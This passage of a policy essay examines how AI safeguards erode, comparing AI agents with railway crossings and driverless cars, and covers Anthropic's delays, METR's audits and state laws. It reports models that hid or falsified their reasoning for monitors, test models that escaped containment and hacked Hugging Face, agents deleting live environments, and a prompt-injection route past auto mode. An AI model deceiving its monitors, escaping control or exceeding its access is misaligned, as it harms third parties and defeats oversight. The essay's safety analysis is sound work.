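That estimate doesn't cover Anthropic's main stated reason for the delay. If thieves could have stolen the new model's weights in November but can't in January, the six weeks were worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Outsiders can't yet judge whether security will improve that much. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress, and has said it may extend the delay.

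The waiting period has a larger effect if Anthropic applies it to every new model. The table gives estimates of how far a wait would push back three milestones. The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's. The last is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it doesn't independently confirm Lifland's estimates.

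| Length of wait | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

These delays set research back little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would let a company do research 25% faster. In a 14-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 14 ÷ 1.25 = 11.2 days with the new model, so it loses 2.8 days. If the new model would double the pace, the company loses seven days. Keeping the promise to wait therefore slows research most when AI contributes most to it.

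In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) made a deliberately generous estimate of how much time Anthropic would gain by waiting 14 days with each new generation of Claude. If six more generations remained before people lost control, and nothing happened during each wait, the company would gain 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

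Much of this disagreement is about what competitors would do next. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposed that things had about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moved quickly and 60% if a rival did. On those numbers, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome unless it persuades others to stop. If that chance rose to 95% when everyone stopped, stopping alone would be worthwhile only if it were more than 57% likely to persuade the others. All of these probabilities are guesses, and someone who put the 80% figure much lower would reach Häggström's answer.

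### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic assesses its own models in periodic risk reports. In August it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed that judgement in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker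 than the public evidence suggested.

This is limited reassurance, since the assessment covered models as of July. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm stops being safe when it becomes more capable.

METR also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and measures its own models against it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the company's policy changes.

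Anthropic said in the public version of the report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but accepted in the private version that it plausibly had (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The public version therefore made the answer look clearer than it was. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

### Looking inside without a veto

METR's access has improved over the year. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September summary, worked unpaid and let Anthropic edit the text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review of misalignment, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

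That month Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to keep out information that could help competitors, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But other researchers can't check how METR reached them.

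Anthropic compares these assessors to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about authority seems right, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can give the bank orders. The objection that METR is too close to Anthropic seems weaker, because METR found serious faults in a review that Anthropic could still have blocked.

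### What employees fear

For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been hard or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

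The sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for human monitors. Developers who let models work unsupervised often read their reasoning to look for trouble, so hiding or falsifying it would weaken that safeguard.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The test incidents support that point, since they involved no public release. So a company can't solve the problem by selling only its weaker models.

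Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what share of the staff agree with them, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the sources have seen models that outsiders haven't, and their doubts about containment are consistent with METR's doubts about Anthropic's safeguards.

### What loosens the limits

Every delay reduces a developer's lead over its competitors. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

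His strategy gives Anthropic another reason to stay ahead. Under what he calls a "Race to the Top", the company adopts safer practices and uses competition for staff and customers to push rivals to copy them. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals then join both the safety race and the capabilities race, which is not worth it if the leader's safety standard is still inadequate.

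Revenue is the more familiar pressure, and the Axios sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Investors did not seem to mind the training delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had started trading only that month, rose about 7% after the announcement. Rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

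The pressure to use models in a company's own research may be the hardest to resist. A company that withholds a model from customers loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one, which its rivals can't do. A waiting period before internal use takes away that advantage too, which may help explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while proposing 60 to 90 for everyone.

Anthropic has already loosened an important promise in its responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it will require as its models become more capable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who says the policy's third version abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. He also says that a separate compliance framework puts no binding limits on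 internal use. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Dropping the commitments to slow down or stop was formal erosion unless something equally strong replaced them, and a delay that Anthropic can choose to end is weaker than a promise to stop.

### Who can refuse?

Several American states now regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

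| Check | What it requires or allows | Can it stop a developer from relaxing a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own policy | Delays to training, release or internal use | Only until the developer changes the policy |
| Embedded assessors | Access to internal evidence; published findings, with redactions | No |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No, mainly disclosure |
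| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | No, mainly disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits from 2028 | No, but an auditor may expose a broken promise |
| Federal export controls | Forced withdrawal of a model | Yes, as in June 2026 |

California's law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. But the developer writes that framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. British officials had similar freedom with the Requirements for automatic crossings. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

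Disclosure can still make a developer reconsider weakening its framework, because staff, customers and legislators can object if they know about the change. A report of one accident may also help prevent another. But as at railway crossings and in drone airspace, only a body with the power to refuse a change can stop it, and that body may decide to allow it.

Amodei now wants the US government to have that power over both commercial releases and internal training and use. This goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in the autumn. Calvin criticised that bill for making it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model. Lifland also supports the power, although he doubts that officials could avoid contested judgement calls. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI model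 might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because training taught it to game the test.

Inspectors have no numerical limit on the danger of an AI model comparable to the American speed limit for trains at road crossings. A compulsory waiting period would be easier to enforce because anyone with access to the company's records could count the days. Officials would still have to decide which models were enough of an advance to require it.

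## What do these histories predict for AI agents?

The histories of railways, factories and driverless cars suggest five predictions about AI agents. Much of what AI companies have done is already known, so matching that record is only weak support for a prediction. Each prediction therefore needs an observation that could still prove it wrong.

### Easy uses first

Regulators and developers tend to relax a limit first under conditions where the risk looks low, then drop those conditions one by one. British officials at first allowed automatic half-barriers only on quiet roads with slow trains, and removed both conditions within about eight years. California let Cruise charge for driverless rides at night before letting it charge for them all day.

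The timing of AI agent releases fits these histories well. ChatGPT's first browsing tool could read web pages but not submit forms. Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan on 24 March 2026, opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, and made it the default on several plans on 14 August, 143 days after the preview began. The "low risk" part fits less well. A Team customer's files are no safer to delete than anyone else's, so the preview limited the number of people exposed without reducing the possible loss to each of them.

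Auto mode still returns to manual approval after repeated blocks and asks a person about some critical deletions. Either condition could be removed next. If both survive another two years while agents take on much more work, the prediction will have failed for this product. If Anthropic instead dropped one after publishing a test that showed it prevented nothing, the removal would fit the prediction but wouldn't be erosion.

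### Rules that follow the product

Formal rules often arrive after the product is on the market. Universal Robots sold robot arms for use without fences for seven years before ISO published force limits. Arizona began asking for written statements about driverless cars only after Waymo had started running them there. British railway crossings are an exception, because the railways needed Parliament's permission to depart from an 1845 law. No comparable law restricts AI agents, so formal rules for them are more likely to come after they are in use, as happened with robot arms.

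So far, safeguards for AI have lagged behind its use. Amazon's engineers were already using AI tools when a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, acknowledged in an internal note that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not fully established, according to Fortune (2026), citing CNBC. Congress has been slower still. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment, shared discoveries with one another and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still thought the chance of a federal AI safety law before the November election might be remote.

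A legislature or standards body could prove this prediction wrong by acting first, for instance by setting a maximum miss rate for automated approval in a kind of agent that nobody sells yet.

### Compared with whom?

Defenders of a replacement safeguard often compare it with tired or careless people, not with the original safeguard working as designed. In 1956 Britain's chief railway inspector cited unreliable gatekeepers as a reason to automate crossings. Waymo compares its cars with ordinary drivers, including drunk ones. Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts".

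AI practice fits this prediction more closely than the others. The comparison is fair for customers who click through permission prompts, as most of the 1,053 testers did. But a prompt works as designed only if someone reads it, and a careful reviewer could catch more than auto mode does.

There are exceptions here too. Colonel McMullen at least compared the new crossings with protected gates, and Anthropic warned that auto mode might be a step backwards for people who checked every action. The prediction would no longer hold if developers routinely published comparisons with attentive experts working on their own live systems, or with a sandbox left switched on.

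### Who gets the blame

After an accident, the company or regulator tends to blame the user first and then restore only part of the protection. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts that Tesla's first statement heavily emphasised the driver's duty to stay engaged. Investigators later found that the car's design had allowed the driver to disengage for long periods.

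Amazon responded in a similar way to an outage in December 2025. Its engineers had let an AI agent called Kiro make changes to a cloud service, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also described the outage as extremely limited, but still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

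Misconfigured access may well have caused the outage. An agent's access settings serve the same purpose as the fence around a robot, so it also matters why one person's mistake could remove them.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages, one of which reportedly led to about 120,000 lost orders. The company then planned 90 days of stricter reviews for critical code, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would also need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

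Amazon denied that it had introduced any new approval rule for AI tools. It said only one of the outages involved such a tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal page. It again cited user error but this time admitted that its own systems had let the error spread too far. If The Safety Mag's account is right, the extra protection was temporary and covered only some systems, which fits the prediction.

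OpenAI's response to the July break-in counts against the prediction that safeguards will erode. OpenAI said the break-in should never have occurred and faulted itself for not applying its existing safeguards to the tests. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold after that (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The new protections go further than those in place before the break-in and add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

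However, OpenAI had no customer to blame, because it ran the tests itself. A better test would be an accident in which an agent running on settings a customer chose harms somebody else. If the developer responded by permanently tightening the defaults for everyone, without first pointing to the customer's settings, the prediction would look wrong.

### A cheaper version

An accident can make the protected version of a machine so expensive that a cheaper, less protected one spreads. After the Hixon accident, the price of a half-barrier crossing rose by about 50%, and British Rail turned to crossings with no barrier. This prediction is less certain than the others because it rests on only one case.

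OpenAI's extra 20% applies only to parts of training. If those parts made up half of its computing bill for training, that bill would rise by 10%, which probably wouldn't drive many customers away. But while British Rail had to wait years for approval to use its cheaper crossing more widely, users of AI agents can already turn off the permission prompts and skip the sandbox. OpenAI also expects other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities behind the July break-in soon. Users can run an open model on their own computers without paying for its developer's monitoring.

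Nobody has yet shown that the new costs are pushing people towards less protected agents, but usage figures could settle the question. The crossings would be a poor guide to AI agents if the share of agent work done without a sandbox or a reviewer stayed the same after a serious accident, or if somebody quickly made protected agents cheaper, as Network Rail eventually did for protected crossings with its add-on barriers.

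### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI agent, unlike a train, may look for a way round a safeguard, and it can hide what it has done. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools for observing them as critical to security. A safeguard can therefore weaken without anyone relaxing a rule or wedging a gate open, which makes erosion more likely than the older cases suggest. Clean records are also less informative, because an agent that hides its mistakes may leave the same log as one that makes none.

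Attackers adapt as well. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell an agent to download some files before running its tests. The download tool is malicious and sends out the user's data. Each step looks like ordinary programming, and Willison wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent the attack.

Software has no equivalent of the 280-newton limit on a blow to the chest. The same delete command may remove junk files in one folder and destroy a business in another. Without an absolute limit, developers have to judge a check by comparison, and the easiest comparison is with tired users. This strengthens the prediction about low benchmarks. A company can still cap how much an agent spends or how many records it deletes in an hour, and backups limit the loss, but none of these measures helps much once private data has leaked.

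Gatekeepers mostly made mistakes one at a time, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose 10,000 companies rely on an automated check that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing badly on any given day. If the failures are independent, there is about one accident a day, and everybody soon learns of the problem. If all the copies fail together, the first accident comes after 27 years on average and hits all 10,000 companies at once. The average number of accidents is the same, but in the second case years without an accident would be very weak evidence that the check is safe. Developers would then find it easier to keep dropping conditions, because every step would seem to have gone well.

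The changes are also happening faster. British officials took eight years to loosen their limits, while auto mode went from preview to default in less than five months. This leaves less time for a rare accident to happen between steps, and legislators are likely to fall even further behind. On the other hand, British officials had very little operating experience when they dropped the speed limit for trains. Thousands of agents can gain experience at once, so developers should find common faults sooner and have less excuse for relaxing a limit without evidence.

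Finally, an agent may harm people who never chose to use one. A programmer whose own files are at risk has some reason to leave the sandbox on, but Hugging Face and the four other services that OpenAI's models hacked had no say in OpenAI's precautions. Passengers on trains at half-barrier crossings were in much the same position. Separation is more likely to erode when the person who saves time isn't the one at risk, though it is also harder to blame the user after an accident. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to the news site Common Dreams, and several attorneys general showed interest.

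### Could software do better?

There is a good case that AI will avoid the worst of this history, because automated checks can improve within months, faster than any railway could have improved its gates. A fence doesn't get better at stopping people, and a gatekeeper in 1950 could make the same mistakes as one in 1850. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This was an easier test than catching the next incident will be, because OpenAI already knew what to look for.

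Developers can also restore limits quickly. A company that runs its own AI model can change the default for every customer overnight, whereas British Rail needed more than five years to add barriers to its riskier open crossings after Lockington.

Someone still has to notice the problem and act on it. An internal team at OpenAI saw unauthorised internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn how significant the warning signs were.

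OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work. An agent deleting files as fast as Claude Code allegedly did in September could remove about 1.7 million in that hour. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would be much better suited to the speed at which agents act.

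Customers may also find it hard to go back to tighter limits. A programmer who leaves several agents working overnight can't return to approving each command without losing most of that work. Open models are even harder to restrict, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Being able to tighten limits quickly is therefore an advantage mainly for models that the developer still runs, and only if the developer is willing to upset its customers.

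### Others who have made the comparison

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance to AI in a 2025 essay. *Feeding on Garbage* quotes his definition, a "gradual and systemic over-reliance" on the output of language models. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) recommended Rehberger's essay and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a loss big enough to make headlines.

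*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed argument of this kind. It compares AI companies with the organisations behind *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and finds the same four conditions in each industry: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, warnings that don't reach decision-makers, and weakening outside oversight. At Boeing, for example, its own employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator was meant to oversee. This arrangement closely resembles that of AI developers that write and apply their own safety frameworks.

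Barkett and colleagues accept that three disasters can't show how often such conditions lead to disaster, and that the AI evidence is also consistent with companies learning as they go. They suggest that if companies are learning, their safety policies should change after new information about safety, whereas policies that become more permissive after competitive events, such as a rival's release, would point to slipping standards. OpenAI's new protections after July look like learning, but a single change is weak evidence. Incidents and new models also arrive every few weeks, so researchers may struggle to say which one prompted a revision.

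*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating AI as so new that safety has to be reinvented. It argues that safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines, so a model's benchmark score can't establish it. The July break-in supports this, since OpenAI had monitoring that it hadn't switched on for those tests. The paper also rejects the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. That goes too far if it draws attention away from the model, because older safety research rarely dealt with machines that searched for gaps in the safeguards around them.

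Dobbe draws seven lessons from the work of software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson. One is that systems tend to move towards higher risk, but people can predict this and watch for early signs. Another is that blame is "the enemy of safety". Dobbe proposes audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, but cautions that none of these methods transfers easily to AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) also draws on Leveson's work to make a related case against purely technical approaches.

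Leveson's method of hazard analysis, known as STPA, asks how each control in a system could fail to prevent a loss. Dobbe lists four ways, which are easy to apply to a permission prompt:

- The user approves a dangerous command.
- The prompt never appears, because an old rule lets the command through.
- The user presses stop after the files have gone.
- The user leaves "don't ask again" switched on after finishing the task that needed it.

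The study of 1,053 testers measured only the first. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the same method to study how people might lose control of AI systems.

Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents. Methods designed for older machines may therefore miss some of the ways AI agents fail.

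### What the cases recommend

The simplest measure is to make the safe option the easiest one. Claude Code could start with its sandbox on and the most commonly needed folders and websites already allowed. Any bypass could expire when the session ends, since the German survey of machine guards suggested that people often leave safeguards bypassed. Dobbe also cites Leveson's advice to let operators see and reverse errors before they do harm. For example, deleted files could go into a holding area that the agent can't empty.

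Developers should count exposure as well as accidents. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic found Claude models had reached real outside systems in six of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, or about one in 23,500. The tests ran with safeguards off, so this isn't the rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. If developers published similar figures for everyday work, outsiders could calculate both the risk per command and the total harm.

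METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder. The agents should not be able to alter those logs.

Companies can decide in advance what would make them restore a limit. OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, and the company paused some training after judging that its unreleased Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. The break-in had also happened by then, so the policy may not have been the only reason for the pause.

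Barkett and colleagues want enforceable conditions for reversing a release, and think a company should have to show that each new stage is safe before starting it.

For an automated check, such a condition could be a numerical threshold. Suppose a developer slips 100 dangerous but disarmed commands into ordinary sessions each week, and the check normally misses 11. The developer promises to bring back human approval for live systems if the check misses more than 20 in any week. At the normal miss rate, chance alone would trigger this about once in seven years. If the true miss rate rose to 25%, the rule would have about an 85% chance of triggering in the first week. People also miss most dangerous commands when they see too many prompts, so the developer would have to restrict what agents can do when it brings back human approval.

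The remaining measure is an outside body that can refuse a change. Most published proposals don't call for one. Barkett and colleagues want someone inside each company to be able to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and an outside investigator modelled on the NTSB. *9 seconds*, an essay about an agent that deleted a company's database, also recommends no-blame investigations like the NTSB's. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony. Any of these would help people learn from accidents. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, as it did to Arizona after the death in Tempe.

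A veto works best with a rule that inspectors can check, such as the American speed limit for trains at road crossings. For AI agents, the rule might forbid them to delete the only copy of live data, or gain access to another organisation's systems, without a person's approval. Developers would need the outside body's consent to relax it. Users could still take risks with their own files. The body would also have to publish its evidence for each decision, which might discourage it from dropping limits as readily as Britain's Ministry of Transport did.
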